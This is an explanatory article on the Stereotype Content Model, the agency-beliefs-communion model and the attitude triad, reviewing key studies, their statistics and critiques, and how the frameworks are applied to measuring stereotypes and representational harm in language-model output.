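# The Stereotype Content Model and the ABC models of stereotypes in the analysis of generated text

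## What stereotypes are, and why "ABC" names two different models

The Stereotype Content Model (SCM) and the ABC model of stereotypes are two social psychology frameworks for describing what people believe about social groups. The SCM, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, describes stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth and competence. The ABC model, which Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, uses agency, beliefs and communion instead. Psychologists built both models to study people, and computer scientists have since applied them to text, including the stories, character sketches and answers that language models generate.

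### Groups, traits and stereotypes

In this literature, a social group is any set of people whom others class together, usually by gender, race, age, religion or nationality, but sometimes by occupation. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues, 2025) mentions "techies" as a group that people stereotype even though it has no demographic boundary. A trait is a characteristic that people treat as a lasting part of someone, such as honesty, cleverness, shyness or bossiness.

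A stereotype is a widely shared belief about the traits of people in a social group. The word comes from printing, where it meant a solid metal plate used to print identical pages. Schneider (2004), in *The Psychology of Stereotyping*, credits the journalist Walter Lippmann with first using it in its modern sense, in the 1922 book *Public Opinion*. Lippmann thought the pictures people carry in their heads cause errors but that nobody could do without them, because modern life leaves no time to get to know every stranger.

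This definition allows a stereotype to be true or false, flattering or unflattering. Schneider defends this breadth through an imagined argument between a psychologist and a member of the public. If stereotypes had to be false, it would be hard to say how many exceptions a generalisation needs before it counts as one. Most people who meet a bear in the woods come to no harm, yet hardly anyone would give up the generalisation that bears are dangerous. Requiring stereotypes to be unflattering is also a problem, because whether a belief is flattering can depend on the setting. The belief that gay men are artistic is a compliment at a fund-raiser for the arts but not on a building site.

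Other definitions differ mainly in whether a stereotype has to be a belief. The University of Minnesota textbook chapter *Stereotypes, Prejudice, and Discrimination* defines stereotypes as the positive or negative beliefs people hold about a group. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) defines them more loosely, as characteristics associated with a social category. The looser definition suits generated text, because a text can link a group to a trait whether or not whatever produced it believes the link.

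Psychologists distinguish stereotypes from impressions. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) describes an impression as concerning the inferred characteristics of another person, and a stereotype as concerning people as members of a group. Frequent association between a group and an attribute is not enough to make something a stereotype. Davani and colleagues point out that French kings in the 1600s were white as a matter of historical fact. They want any record of a stereotype to include the target group, the attribute, the nature of the link between them, who holds the stereotype and in what setting. They note that stereotypes about African Americans are common in the United States and rooted in its history, but much less prevalent in South Asia.

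### A stereotype without an insult

Here is an invented character sketch of the kind a language model might generate:

> Edith is eighty-one and lives next door. She is gentle and cheerful, she bakes for the whole street, and she has a kind word for everyone. Her nephew looks after the bills.

Nothing in it is rude. The trait words (gentle, cheerful, kind) all describe how Edith treats other people. Only the baking concerns what she can do, and in the last sentence someone younger takes over her affairs. The reader gets the impression of a sweet old lady who cannot quite manage. If she were forty-one, readers would need an explanation for the last sentence, but because she is eighty-one they can fill it in from the stereotype.

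A filter that looks for slurs or hostility would pass this text. In their survey *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) give this as the reason to study stereotypes separately from hate speech, which is often openly hostile, while a stereotype can pass as ordinary description. Praise can also contain a stereotype. Davani and colleagues discuss the sentence "women are polite", which sounds like a compliment but reflects a long history of expecting politeness and servitude from women, and which could skew a job recommendation system.

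Edith alone is very little evidence of stereotyping, since plenty of women of eighty-one bake and some leave the bills to a nephew. There is more reason to suspect it if a model generates a thousand sketches of women in their eighties and nearly all the women bake and almost none runs a business.

### Generated text and representational harm

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce fluent language in response to an input. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The input, usually a question or instruction from the user, is called the prompt, and the output is called generated text. Researchers can ask a model about a group directly, as Nicolas and Caliskan did when they prompted three models of the time for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories. They can also ask for a story about one person, as with Edith, and work out which traits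 the story assigns. Nicolas and Caliskan note that models reproduce many human stereotypes because they learn from text that people wrote.

Representational harm is harm done by portraying a group in a demeaning or narrow way, apart from any decision made about its members. Researchers coined the term to distinguish it from allocational harm, in which a system unfairly deprives people of a job, a loan or a home. Much of the early work on fairness in machine learning dealt with allocational harm, according to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023). An image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women can affect what people believe about women and medicine, and through that the standing of women, even though it doesn't immediately deprive anyone of anything.

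In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system does from its effects. In their account, a text stereotypes when it presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and treats some characteristic as a sign of really belonging. The resulting harm is that this further entrenches a hierarchy that gives some groups more power, status and opportunity than others. They count positive and neutral stereotypes as well as negative ones, and give the "model minority" image as a flattering example. Their definition fits a general statement about a group more easily than it fits the sketch of Edith, which never compares old women with anyone.

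For cases like hers, the aggregate matters more. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) describes one line of research that finds harm only in the aggregate, when some groups repeatedly and disproportionately receive certain attributes, even if no single label is objectionable. In image search, for instance, researchers found women labelled "smiling" or "beautiful" and men labelled "leaders" or "engineers". Other researchers look for individual outputs that are degrading in themselves, or for groups that a system leaves out.

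Engelmann and Susser think that generative systems have made all of this more urgent. A credit-scoring model represents a person only as a borrower, while a chatbot can describe any group in any setting and play the part of one of its members. They also doubt the usual remedy of making portrayals more accurate, because groups have no fixed boundaries, their members disagree about what a fair portrait would be, and an accurate portrait can help keep a group in a subordinate position. If they are right, a researcher who finds that generated text portrays women in their eighties as kind and helpless has found a pattern worth debating, but comparing it with survey data would not settle the debate.

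### From lists of traits to a few dimensions

The first well-known measurements of stereotypes did not use dimensions. In 1933 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly asked Princeton students to choose from a list the traits that described each of ten racial and ethnic groups. A trait counted as part of a group's stereotype if enough students chose it. Schneider reports that 78% described Germans as scientific-minded, 84% described Black people as superstitious and 54% described Turks as cruel. Katz and Braly thought the students agreed too much for their own dealings with these groups to be the only cause. They attributed the agreement largely to a public attitude towards the group's name, which is why "widely shared" belongs in the definition of a stereotype.

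Psychologists repeated the study at Princeton about every twenty years and found that the stereotypes mostly grew more favourable and that students agreed on them less. But each round produced a separate list of traits for every group, with no principled way to compare two groups that share no traits or to predict the stereotype of a group nobody had asked about. Fiske and colleagues call the original study "unencumbered by theory" and object that its successors uncovered no dimensions or principles either. In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022) add that the checklist shows which traits people recognise when an investigator offers them, but little about which ones come to mind unprompted.

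One simple way to describe stereotypes is on a single scale from bad to good. Katz and Braly's second study, in 1935, seemed to support this, because students' order of preference for the ten groups was identical to the groups' order by the average desirability of their supposed traits. For decades afterwards, psychologists treated stereotypes and prejudice as closely linked. Fiske and colleagues objected that a single scale misses that people can like a group without respecting it, or respect it and dislike it. They instead proposed two dimensions based on what a person wants to know about a stranger. Warmth corresponds to what the stranger intends, and competence to whether the stranger can carry it out. Later work has divided these dimensions and added others. *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, lists six in common use: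 morality, friendliness, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs.

In ten thousand generated sketches, one Edith may be gentle, another sweet and a third warm-hearted. Counting each word separately yields a long table of small numbers. Grouping such words under one dimension lets the analyst add the counts together and compare old women with young men, or one model with another. It also makes it practical to analyze so much text. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske write that human coding of free text is often prohibitively expensive and depends on the instructions the researcher gives. With a word list for each dimension, a computer can do much of the work. If a person describes someone as "smart and friendly" and "friendly" is on the sociability list, the answer counts as sociability content.

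Dimensions also separate questions that a good-or-bad score combines. Nicolas and Caliskan distinguish how often a dimension comes up, whether the group is placed at its high or low end, and how flattering the result is. High does not always mean flattering. "Aggressive" is high on assertiveness, and people disagree about which end of a liberal-to-conservative scale is good. Groups with similar ratings can also differ in how often a dimension comes up. Americans rate nurses and doctors similarly on warmth and competence, but in their own words they talk mostly about warmth for nurses and mostly about competence for doctors. Similarly, Edith's sketch would score very high on favourability, but a count by dimension would show plenty of warmth and almost nothing about competence.

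The drawback is that a scheme captures only what its dimensions cover. If a sketch described Edith as frail or foreign, for example, neither description would fit under warmth or competence.

### Two models with the same initials

In research on stereotypes, "ABC model" means the model of Koch and colleagues, whose dimensions are agency or socioeconomic success, conservative-progressive beliefs, and communion. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, including Fiske and Koch, set out to reconcile five competing models, and they list Koch's model as the "Agency-Beliefs-Communion Model" alongside the SCM. Most papers in language processing, including work by Davani and colleagues, use the term the same way.

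In research on attitudes, "ABC" means affect, behaviour and cognition, the three components of an attitude. The University of Minnesota chapter applies them to social groups. Cognition is the stereotype, affect is the prejudice (the dislike, fear or disgust someone feels) and behaviour is the discrimination that may result.

| Letter | In the model of Koch and colleagues | In attitude research |
|---|---|---|
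| A | Agency: the group's power, status and wealth | Affect: feelings towards the group |
| B | Beliefs: the group's place between conservative and progressive | Behaviour: how people treat the group |
| C | Communion: how trustworthy and likable the group seems | Cognition: what people believe about the group |

The two models are compatible because they classify different things. The attitude triad classifies the ways a person can respond to a group. Koch and colleagues classify the content of one of those responses, the stereotype, so their whole model fits within the C of the triad. The word "belief" is especially confusing because in the triad it refers to what other people believe about a group, while in Koch and colleagues' model it refers to the convictions people attribute to the group.

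Secondary texts make the two models easy to confuse. A teaching text, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Stereotypes, Prejudice and Discrimination*, puts the heading "ABC of Stereotypes, Prejudice and Discrimination" over the attitude triad, and a reader who knows only the title of Koch and colleagues' paper could mistake one model for the other. Even texts that use the right three words can change their meaning. Cignarella and colleagues explain the beliefs dimension as whether a new coworker shares one's own values. In the model, the dimension runs from conservative to progressive, so a conservative and a progressive could agree on where a group falls.

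From here on, "ABC model" means the agency, beliefs and communion model of Koch and colleagues, and "attitude triad" means affect, behaviour and cognition. The attitude triad has its own section, followed by one on the ABC model. The later sections on scoring text use dimensions from the ABC model and the SCM.

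## How warmth and competence describe the image of a group

Psychologists found something like warmth and competence in judgments of individuals decades before anyone applied the pair to groups. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, trace the idea to experiments that Solomon Asch published in 1946. Asch gave participants a list of traits, mostly about ability, that described an imaginary person, and he varied one word. Participants pictured someone capable and wise when the list included "warm", but capable and sly when it included "cold" instead.

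In 1968 Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekanathan asked participants to sort 64 traits into sets likely to occur together in one person. They analyzed the results with multidimensional scaling, which draws a map that places traits close together if people often put them in the same set. Two almost independent directions described the map best. The intellectual direction ran from traits such as "foolish" to traits such as "skillful", and the social direction from traits such as "unsociable" to traits such as "sincere". The map also explains Asch's result, because he had changed his imaginary person's position in the social direction but not in the intellectual one.

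Research on prejudice extended the dimensions of warmth and competence from persons to groups. Gordon Allport's influential 1954 account treated prejudice as antipathy, but some prejudices did not fit. In their 1996 ambivalent sexism theory, Peter Glick and Susan Fiske described two kinds of sexism. Hostile sexism targets women such as feminists and career women, whom people see as capable but cold. Benevolent sexism targets women in traditional roles, especially housewives, whom people see as lovable and in need of a man's protection. It sounds affectionate but helps keep women subordinate.

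Fiske, Glick and two colleagues then asked whether other groups divide in the same way. In a study published in 1999, 42 students rated 17 groups, and most groups were seen as either competent but not warm or warm but not competent. The researchers found several faults in their study. They had chosen the groups themselves, so a critic could say they had picked groups to fit the theory. All the raters were students at one university in Massachusetts. Black people were rated in the middle on both warmth and competence, with no clear image. The 2002 paper that established the SCM was designed to address these problems.

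### Why these two dimensions, and what each contains

The functional argument for warmth and competence is that people need to know a stranger's intentions (warmth) first, and then the stranger's ability to act on them (competence). In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick explain this in evolutionary terms, saying that a social animal has to tell friend from foe at once. The studies below test whether people describe groups by warmth and competence. They don't test the evolutionary explanation, which could be wrong even if the two dimensions are right.

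Warmth and competence each have two facets. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* divides warmth into morality (traits such as honest and trustworthy) and sociability (open, likeable). A charming swindler is high on sociability and low on morality. Competence divides into ability (intelligent, skilful) and assertiveness (confident, ambitious). A brilliant but timid clerk is high on ability and low on assertiveness.

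The early SCM scales mixed the facets. In 2002 Fiske and colleagues first measured warmth with "tolerant", "warm", "good natured" and "sincere", but only "sincere" is clearly about morality. Their first competence scale included "competitive" and "independent" alongside "intelligent". Cuddy and colleagues prefer "competence" to "agency" because "agency" stresses taking action, and a person can have a skill without using it.

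### Three hypotheses and four kinds of image

The 2002 paper set out three main hypotheses. The first is that warmth and competence distinguish the images of different groups. The second is that many of these images are mixed, high on one dimension and low on the other. The third is that the images follow from social structure, with people seeing high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold.

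Crossing the two dimensions gives four quadrants. Groups with low status that compete with nobody, such as elderly people, should seem warm but incompetent. Successful rivals, such as rich people, should seem competent but cold. Groups that people regard as a drain on society, such as welfare recipients, should seem neither warm nor competent. The groups that should seem both warm and competent are the raters' own groups, their allies and the groups a society treats as its norm, such as the middle class in the United States. Each quadrant also has a typical emotion, such as pity or envy.

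Fiske and colleagues argue that mixed images are common because they help keep the social order in place. Calling a subordinate group sweet rewards its members for staying where they are, while calling them incompetent explains their low status. Seeing a successful minority as competent supports the idea that the system rewards merit, while seeing it as cold justifies resenting it. Praise can therefore be a sign of prejudice. Fiske and colleagues note that someone who agrees that Jews are extraordinarily clever is at least as likely to be dangerously anti-Semitic as to be free of that prejudice.

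### How the 2002 studies worked

To avoid hand-picking the groups, the researchers asked 31 students and residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, to list the types of people that society sorts into groups. Black people came up most often (74% of lists), followed by Hispanic people and rich people (45% each). The final list of 23 groups drew on these answers, but the researchers added some for theoretical reasons, including feminists and "sexy women". They also replaced "Blacks" with two narrower groups, Black professionals and poor Blacks, to find out why the general label had received middling ratings.

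In the first study, 73 students and 38 other adults rated every group on 26 items, giving 598 ratings each. Items took the form "As viewed by society, how competent are members of this group?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Participants read that the researchers were not interested in personal beliefs. Asking for society's view makes people less anxious about seeming prejudiced. It also suits a theory about shared images, because a person can know a stereotype without accepting it.

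It is harder to tell whether participants followed the instruction. The researchers compared the answers of white women, white men and members of minorities in 280 statistical tests, and only 8% showed a difference, as one would expect if everyone was reporting the same public image. However, the items about competition asked whether a group's gains would hurt "people like me", and the researchers conceded that they should have worded these differently.

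Averaging across participants gave each group a competence score and a warmth score, which together placed it as a point on a map. Cluster analysis then sorted nearby points into clusters. The method starts with each group in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the clusters whose union adds least to the spread within them. When a merger joins clusters that are much farther apart than those merged before, the researcher uses the number of clusters that existed just before it. A second procedure then assigns each group to one of that many clusters. Choosing the stopping point takes some judgment, but 16 of the 23 groups fell into the same clusters for students and other adults, however many clusters the researchers allowed.

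With the new labels, Black professionals joined the competent but cold cluster, and poor Blacks joined poor whites and welfare recipients at the bottom of both scales. The two images had apparently cancelled each other out in the earlier study, which placed Black people in the middle. The same could be true of other groups in the middle, such as gay men, although the data could not show whether raters had opposite subgroups in mind or no clear image.

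In the second study, 148 students rated 25 groups. Pilot participants had named the groups, and this time they also listed their own groups and groups of very low status. The researchers excluded drug dealers because their warmth score was far below that of any other group. The remaining 24 groups formed five clusters.

| Cluster | Groups | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, less warm | Asian people, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 |
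| Warm, less competent | Disabled people, elderly people, people with intellectual disabilities | 2.28 | 3.73 |
| Low on both | Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 |
| High on both | Christians, middle-class people, students, white people, women | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Middle | Black people, blue-collar workers, gay men, Hispanic people, Muslims, Native Americans, young people | 3.16 | 3.14 |

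The high-high cluster did not appear in the first study because that study had not asked about the raters' own groups. "Cold" is a relative term here. The competent cluster scored 3.23 on warmth, slightly above the middle cluster, so its image is mixed only compared with the warmest groups and with its own very high competence.

The number of mixed images depends on the criterion. Nine of the 24 groups qualify if a group must both fall in one of the two mixed clusters and have significantly different warmth and competence scores. If a significant difference is enough, 19 do. The looser test includes Muslims, whose competence score exceeded their warmth score by only 0.20 points, and students, who were in the high-high cluster. Cuddy and colleagues use this looser test when they report that, on average, 83% of groups in the American samples scored higher on one dimension than on the other,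 so that figure doesn't show how many groups have a strongly mixed image.

The third study tested whether the results were specific to Massachusetts. It used a short questionnaire about six groups, which was given to five samples: students in Colorado, adults in Massachusetts and Wisconsin, and retired people in Florida and Illinois. In the fourth study, 55 students, the ninth and last sample, answered questions about the emotions that each group arouses.

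### Elderly people and rich people on the map

The short questionnaire measured competence with two items ("confident" and "competent") and warmth with two others ("sincere" and "warm"). For example, a participant who rated elderly people 3 on both competence items gave them a competence score of 3. The researchers averaged these scores over participants and samples to place each group on the map. Elderly people scored 3.02 on competence and 4.15 on warmth, while rich people scored 4.34 on competence and 2.48 on warmth.

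On a plot with competence on the horizontal axis and warmth on the vertical axis, elderly people are towards the top left and rich people are at the bottom right. The two groups are 1.32 points apart on competence and 1.67 on warmth, on a scale that spans only four points. Raters put elderly people's competence almost exactly at the midpoint, so they rated this group as much less competent than warm, but not explicitly as incompetent. The retired Floridians, whose average age was 61, reported the same pattern. Edith, as described in her character sketch, would be in roughly the same position as elderly people.

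According to the third hypothesis, the two groups are far apart because of their social positions. Elderly people hold few prestigious jobs and threaten few people's prospects, so raters see them as harmless and not very capable. Rich people are obviously successful and control resources that others want.

### Status, competition and the size of the correlations

To test this explanation, Fiske and colleagues also asked participants how prestigious each group's jobs were, how successful the group was, and whether its gains came at other people's expense. They calculated the correlations in two ways. At group level, they averaged all the ratings of each group and correlated the averages across groups. At individual level, they calculated a correlation for each participant and averaged those correlations.

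| Sample | Status and competence, group level | Status and competence, individual level | Competition and warmth, group level | Competition and warmth, individual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, students | .98 | .83 | −.68 | −.22 |
| Study 1, other adults | .97 | .64 | −.53 | −.11 |
| Study 2 | .98 | .88 | −.64 | −.31 |
| Study 3, five samples | .97 | .87 | −.69 | −.36 |

The correlation of .98 between status and competence is so high that the researchers might have measured the same thing twice. They replied that people could have attributed high status to luck or cheating. For the second study they also removed "well educated" from the status items because it overlaps with "intelligent", and the correlation stayed at .98. Later experiments are more helpful because a correlation cannot show the direction of influence. Cuddy and colleagues describe studies in which people looked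 at photographs of expensive and cheap houses and judged the competence of the residents. Participants who believed that people generally get what they deserve linked status to competence more strongly.

Competition is a much weaker predictor of perceived warmth. In the first study, about a quarter of participants gave answers that contradicted the hypothesis, and the researchers wondered whether some had rushed through the 598 ratings and marked the groups they liked high on everything. The link was somewhat stronger with the shorter questionnaires, but an individual-level correlation of −.36 still leaves most of the variation in perceived warmth unexplained.

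In the first study, competition also correlated unexpectedly with competence, probably because the competence scale included the trait "competitive". The researchers dropped that trait and "independent" for the second study, and the correlation disappeared. The change also removed much of the assertiveness facet, so the later scale measured mostly ability.

### Other countries and unequal societies

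Cuddy and colleagues report 20 samples from 17 nations outside the United States, with 1,841 respondents. Some rated American groups, some the member states of the European Union, and others groups that people in their own country had listed. Both mixed clusters appeared in every sample except the one of Muslim Israelis, which produced neither.

When people in seven EU countries rated the 15 states that were then members, they rated no country high or low on both scales. Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain were rated warm but less competent, while Germany and the United Kingdom were rated the most competent and the least warm. In Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, people did not place their own groups at the top of both scales, which Cuddy and colleagues attributed to a norm of modesty. The respondents were mostly university students aged about 21, so the samples are too narrow to support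 the word "universal" in the chapter's title. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* found a significant difference between warmth and competence for 35 of 41 groups, but its respondents were also undergraduates and it used the looser test.

Countries differ in how many groups have a mixed image. *Nations' income inequality predicts ambivalence in stereotype content* (Durante, Fiske and colleagues, 2013) measures this with the correlation between warmth and competence across all the groups in a sample. When the correlation is strongly positive, people see most groups as high on both or low on both, and when it is close to zero, more groups are high on one and low on the other. Across 37 samples with 3,229 respondents, the correlation averaged .40 and ranged from −.19 in Mexico to .91 among Protestants in Northern Ireland. In many of the samples, fewer than half of the groups fell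 in mixed clusters.

Durante and colleagues predicted that unequal societies would have more mixed images, because telling poor people that they are warm makes their poverty easier to accept. They compared the correlation between warmth and competence in each sample with the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one family has it all. The two correlated at −.34, as predicted. National income per head and a measure of how far people accept unequal power did not account for the link.

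An association of that size means that inequality accounts for about 12% of the variation. The 37 samples are not all independent tests, because four came from Bolivia and four from Switzerland, and samples from the same country share one Gini figure. After a correction for unreliable measurement, the simple association fell just short of statistical significance (p = .09), although it was significant when the analysis also included the two rival explanations. A comparison of countries also cannot show that inequality causes the mixed images.

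Conflict may also affect how strongly warmth and competence are correlated. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* found a moderate positive correlation, which fitted Russia's score on an index of peace and conflict better than it fitted the country's level of income inequality. Conflict could also help explain the very high correlation in Northern Ireland, where people may sort groups into allies and enemies. The results from Israel complicate this explanation, because the correlation was .81 among Arab Israelis and only .08 among Jewish Israelis.

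*The Language of Inequality* describes an experiment in which participants who imagined joining a more unequal society saw a wider gap in competence between rich and poor. But *Lay representations of social class* cites another experiment in which inequality made both rich and poor seem less competent. Neither result shows that people make up for the gap by calling the poor warm, which is the argument's central claim.

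### Trading one dimension against the other

That argument resembles an effect that Charles Judd and colleagues reported in 2005 and called compensation. When people compare two groups, they tend to rate the one that seems more competent as less warm, and the one that seems warmer as less competent. According to Durante and colleagues, this trade-off occurs only between warmth and competence. Cuddy and colleagues add that it is especially likely where social norms discourage entirely negative descriptions of a group, since a rater who has called a group less clever can still politely call it friendly.

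Compensation would produce a negative correlation between warmth and competence, and Cuddy and colleagues say most studies of how people perceive others find one. Across whole societies, however, Durante and colleagues found an average positive correlation of .40. The task probably explains the difference. A rater who compares two groups notices the contrast and can balance it, but when a rater judges two dozen, general liking or disliking has more room to affect both ratings. None of the 37 samples had a significantly negative correlation, so even where mixed images were most common, people did not generally rate warmer groups as less competent.

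### Does warmth come first?

Cuddy and colleagues argue that warmth takes priority over competence, because a stranger's intentions matter more to one's safety than the stranger's skills. Much of their evidence comes from the psychologist Bogdan Wojciszke. His participants most often named sincere, honest, cheerful, tolerant and loyal as the most important personality traits. Warmth accounted for 59% of the variation in their overall impressions of people they knew, and competence for 29%. Other researchers found that people recognise words for warmth faster than words for competence, and that they judge trustworthiness more consistently than competence after seeing a face for a tenth of a second.

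A single lapse also does more harm to a reputation for kindness than to one for intelligence. One cruel act can make people doubt all of someone's past kindness, since even cruel people can be nice when it suits them, but people still consider an absent-minded professor intelligent after a foolish mistake.

Several findings suggest that competence can matter more than warmth. People give competence more weight when they depend on someone else's performance, as an employee does on a boss, and when they think about their own actions instead of other people's. Images of groups usually differ more in competence than in warmth. Across the clusters of the second study in 2002, scores covered 2.32 points on competence and 1.37 on warmth. Fiske and colleagues suggested at the time that competence might matter first, since bad intentions are harmless in someone who cannot carry them out. Cuddy and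 colleagues counted 33 competence traits and 17 warmth traits among those that had appeared in the Princeton studies of ethnic stereotypes since 1933.

The evidence that warmth takes priority is therefore strongest for quick impressions of individuals, and it may apply only to part of warmth. Three of Wojciszke's five favourite traits (sincere, honest and loyal) are moral, and *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* reports that morality influences impressions more than sociability does. A central point in the dispute with the ABC model is whether people agree on which groups are warm.

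### Do the rating scales measure what they should?

All of these results depend on short lists of adjectives, which have changed from study to study. In *Universal Dimensions of Individuals' Perception*, Halkias and Diamantopoulos (2020) object that the original scales came from small samples of similar people, who may have been tired by the number of ratings, and that the reasons for keeping or dropping an item were unclear. Later researchers, particularly in marketing, swapped items freely. One study treated "flirty" and "playful" as signs of a warm brand, and another measured personal competence partly with "practical" and "successful". Such studies may disagree because they used different adjectives. Halkias and Diamantopoulos ran seven studies to find items that work in different settings, and they present the result as a correction to the scales rather than a challenge to the model.

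In *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed data from published studies. They preregistered their analysis, making the plan public in advance. It covered 78 datasets from English-speaking participants and 29 from Germans, more than 31,000 people in all. They found that the scales were reliable on average, meaning that ratings of the items within a scale rose and fell together.

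Friehs and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the items measure two separate things, which reliability alone does not show. This method checks whether the data fit the structure the theory requires, in which one underlying judgment produces the answers to all the warmth items and another produces the answers to all the competence items. The researchers tested this separately for each group or other target that participants had rated. Only about 35% of the 1,093 models fitted the data.

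Friehs and colleagues also tested whether the scales allow fair comparisons between groups. If people use the word "confident" more readily for the rich than for the old, the rich will score higher on competence even when people think both groups equally competent. To compare averages fairly, researchers need items that relate to the underlying judgment in the same way for every group, a property called scalar measurement invariance. Friehs and colleagues found it, in full or in part, in about 11% of cases. Yet researchers use the scales most often to compare averages, which is also how they place groups on the map.

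The poor fit may arise because two dimensions are too few. Friehs and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which a model with one warmth factor and one competence factor fitted only 1 of 25 groups, while a model with four narrower factors (trustworthiness, friendliness, efficacy and conscientiousness) fitted 13. This would make sense if people distinguish these facets but the scales blend them.

Proponents of the scales rely on other evidence. In 2002 Fiske and colleagues ran a separate factor analysis for each group and kept only the items that worked for all of them. Friehs and colleagues reply that such analyses often found more factors than the theory expected, although some of the extra factors were there by design because the questionnaires also asked about status, competition and cooperation. Cuddy and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated 300 traits from several rival theories,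 and two factors accounted for almost 90% of the variation. If most trait words vary along the same two dimensions, a researcher's choice of words should matter less. Proponents can also cite the repeated correlation between status and competence, which averaged .90 in the samples of Durante and colleagues.

This evidence supports the rough positions of groups on warmth and competence better than it supports their exact scores. Elderly people and rich people would swap places only if the choice of adjectives shifted the scores by more than a point on both scales, and they kept their places when the adjectives changed. A difference of a fifth of a point, like the one that gave Muslims a "mixed" image in 2002, could easily come from the wording. Claims about how many groups have mixed images depend heavily on differences of that size, and they also involve comparing a group's score on one set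 of adjectives with its score on another.

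## Affect, behaviour and cognition: how beliefs about a group connect to feelings and treatment

Ratings of warmth and competence measure what people believe about a group, not how they feel about its members or treat them. The attitude triad covers beliefs, feelings and treatment. The BIAS map, an extension of the SCM, predicts which feelings and kinds of treatment go with each combination of warmth and competence.

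### Three kinds of response

The psychologists Milton Rosenberg and Carl Hovland gave the triad its best-known definition in *Attitudes organization and change* (Rosenberg, Hovland and colleagues, 1960). They described an attitude as a predisposition to respond to a class of things in certain ways, and sorted the responses into cognitive, affective and behavioural ones. Someone with a negative attitude towards dogs, for example, might believe that dogs bite, feel afraid near one and cross the road to avoid it. According to its subtitle, the book is about consistency among these components, and psychologists have argued ever since about how consistent they are.

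Psychologists who apply the triad to groups call the affective component prejudice, but the word often has a broader meaning. *With malice toward none* (2014) compares 24 definitions of prejudice from research articles and textbooks. Eighteen equate prejudice with a negative attitude or evaluation, four allow the attitude to be positive or negative, and only two identify it with emotional reactions. A paper about "prejudice" in generated text may therefore measure how positive or negative the text is overall without measuring emotion.

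### How well the components agree

If the three components are distinct, measures of them should be related but not interchangeable. Breckler (1984), in *Empirical validation of affect, behavior, and cognition as distinct components of attitude*, argued that a proper test needs some nonverbal measures of feeling and behaviour, and that the object of the attitude, in his case a snake, should be physically present. The three-part model fitted the data well, and the correlations between components ranged from .38 to .71, so any two components shared between about 14% and 50% of their variation. In a second study he used only verbal reports, without a snake, and the correlations were higher. Beliefs, feelings and actions apparently look more consistent when all three are measured only by questionnaire.

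The best-known evidence that the components do not always match is a study Richard LaPiere published in 1934. He travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, asking for rooms and meals at many hotels and restaurants, and also sent the proprietors a questionnaire about accepting Chinese guests. Their answers were far more negative than their behaviour towards the couple. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed later research and found only weak correlations between attitudes and actions. According to one chapter of *Attitude Structure and Function* (Pratkanis, Breckler and Greenwald, 1989), attitudes predict about 10% of the variation in behaviour, even in well-designed studies.

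Defenders of the attitude concept reply that many of these studies compared attitudes and behaviour that did not match. LaPiere's questionnaire asked proprietors to predict what they would do, and the person who answered it was often not the one at the front desk. Whoever met the couple saw two charming, middle-class customers and perhaps a risk of an unpleasant scene in front of other guests. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, describe a better-matched comparison by Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which general attitudes towards being religious predicted an index of 100 religious behaviours well but single acts, such as praying before meals, poorly. Attitudes also predict behaviour better when they come readily to mind or rest on direct experience.

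Anthony Greenwald, who wrote the opening chapter of *Attitude Structure and Function*, thought the definition of an attitude as affect, behaviour and cognition was at fault. Suppose a woman says she would not rent a room to a member of some group. A researcher can count her answer as the behavioural component of her attitude or as the behaviour that her attitude is supposed to predict, so the same answer can serve as evidence on two different questions. Greenwald also objected to looking for an attitude mainly in behaviour towards its object, because prejudiced people may seldom meet the group they dislike, and their prejudice may affect mostly how they behave among people who share it.

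A single component may also be enough to describe an attitude. *Attitude organization and the attitude behavior relation* re-examines a 1979 analysis by Bagozzi and Burnkrant, which separated an affective from a cognitive factor, and concludes that models with a single underlying evaluation are also plausible and have much to recommend them for predicting behaviour. Tormala and Rucker take a position between these views. They define an attitude as one overall evaluation, which can rest on beliefs, feelings and memories of one's own past behaviour. On this definition, the components can disagree without casting doubt on the concept of an attitude, because a person can evaluate something on mixed grounds.

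### The BIAS map

In *The BIAS Map* (2007), Cuddy, Fiske and Glick proposed a more specific link between beliefs, feelings and actions. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether all three were favourable or all three unfavourable. The BIAS map instead predicts that a mixed stereotype produces a mixed emotion and a mixture of help and harm.

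The four emotions come from the SCM. People feel pity for groups they see as warm but not competent, provided the group's troubles seem to be beyond its control. They feel envy towards competent but cold groups, which have what others want and seem to be rivals for it. Envy is difficult to measure because people who admit to it also admit that they lack something. People feel contempt for groups that seem neither warm nor competent, especially when they blame those groups for their position. They tend to feel pity when they attribute poverty to causes outside the poor person's control, and anger when they attribute it to the poor person's own conduct. People feel admiration for a successful group when its success takes nothing away from them.

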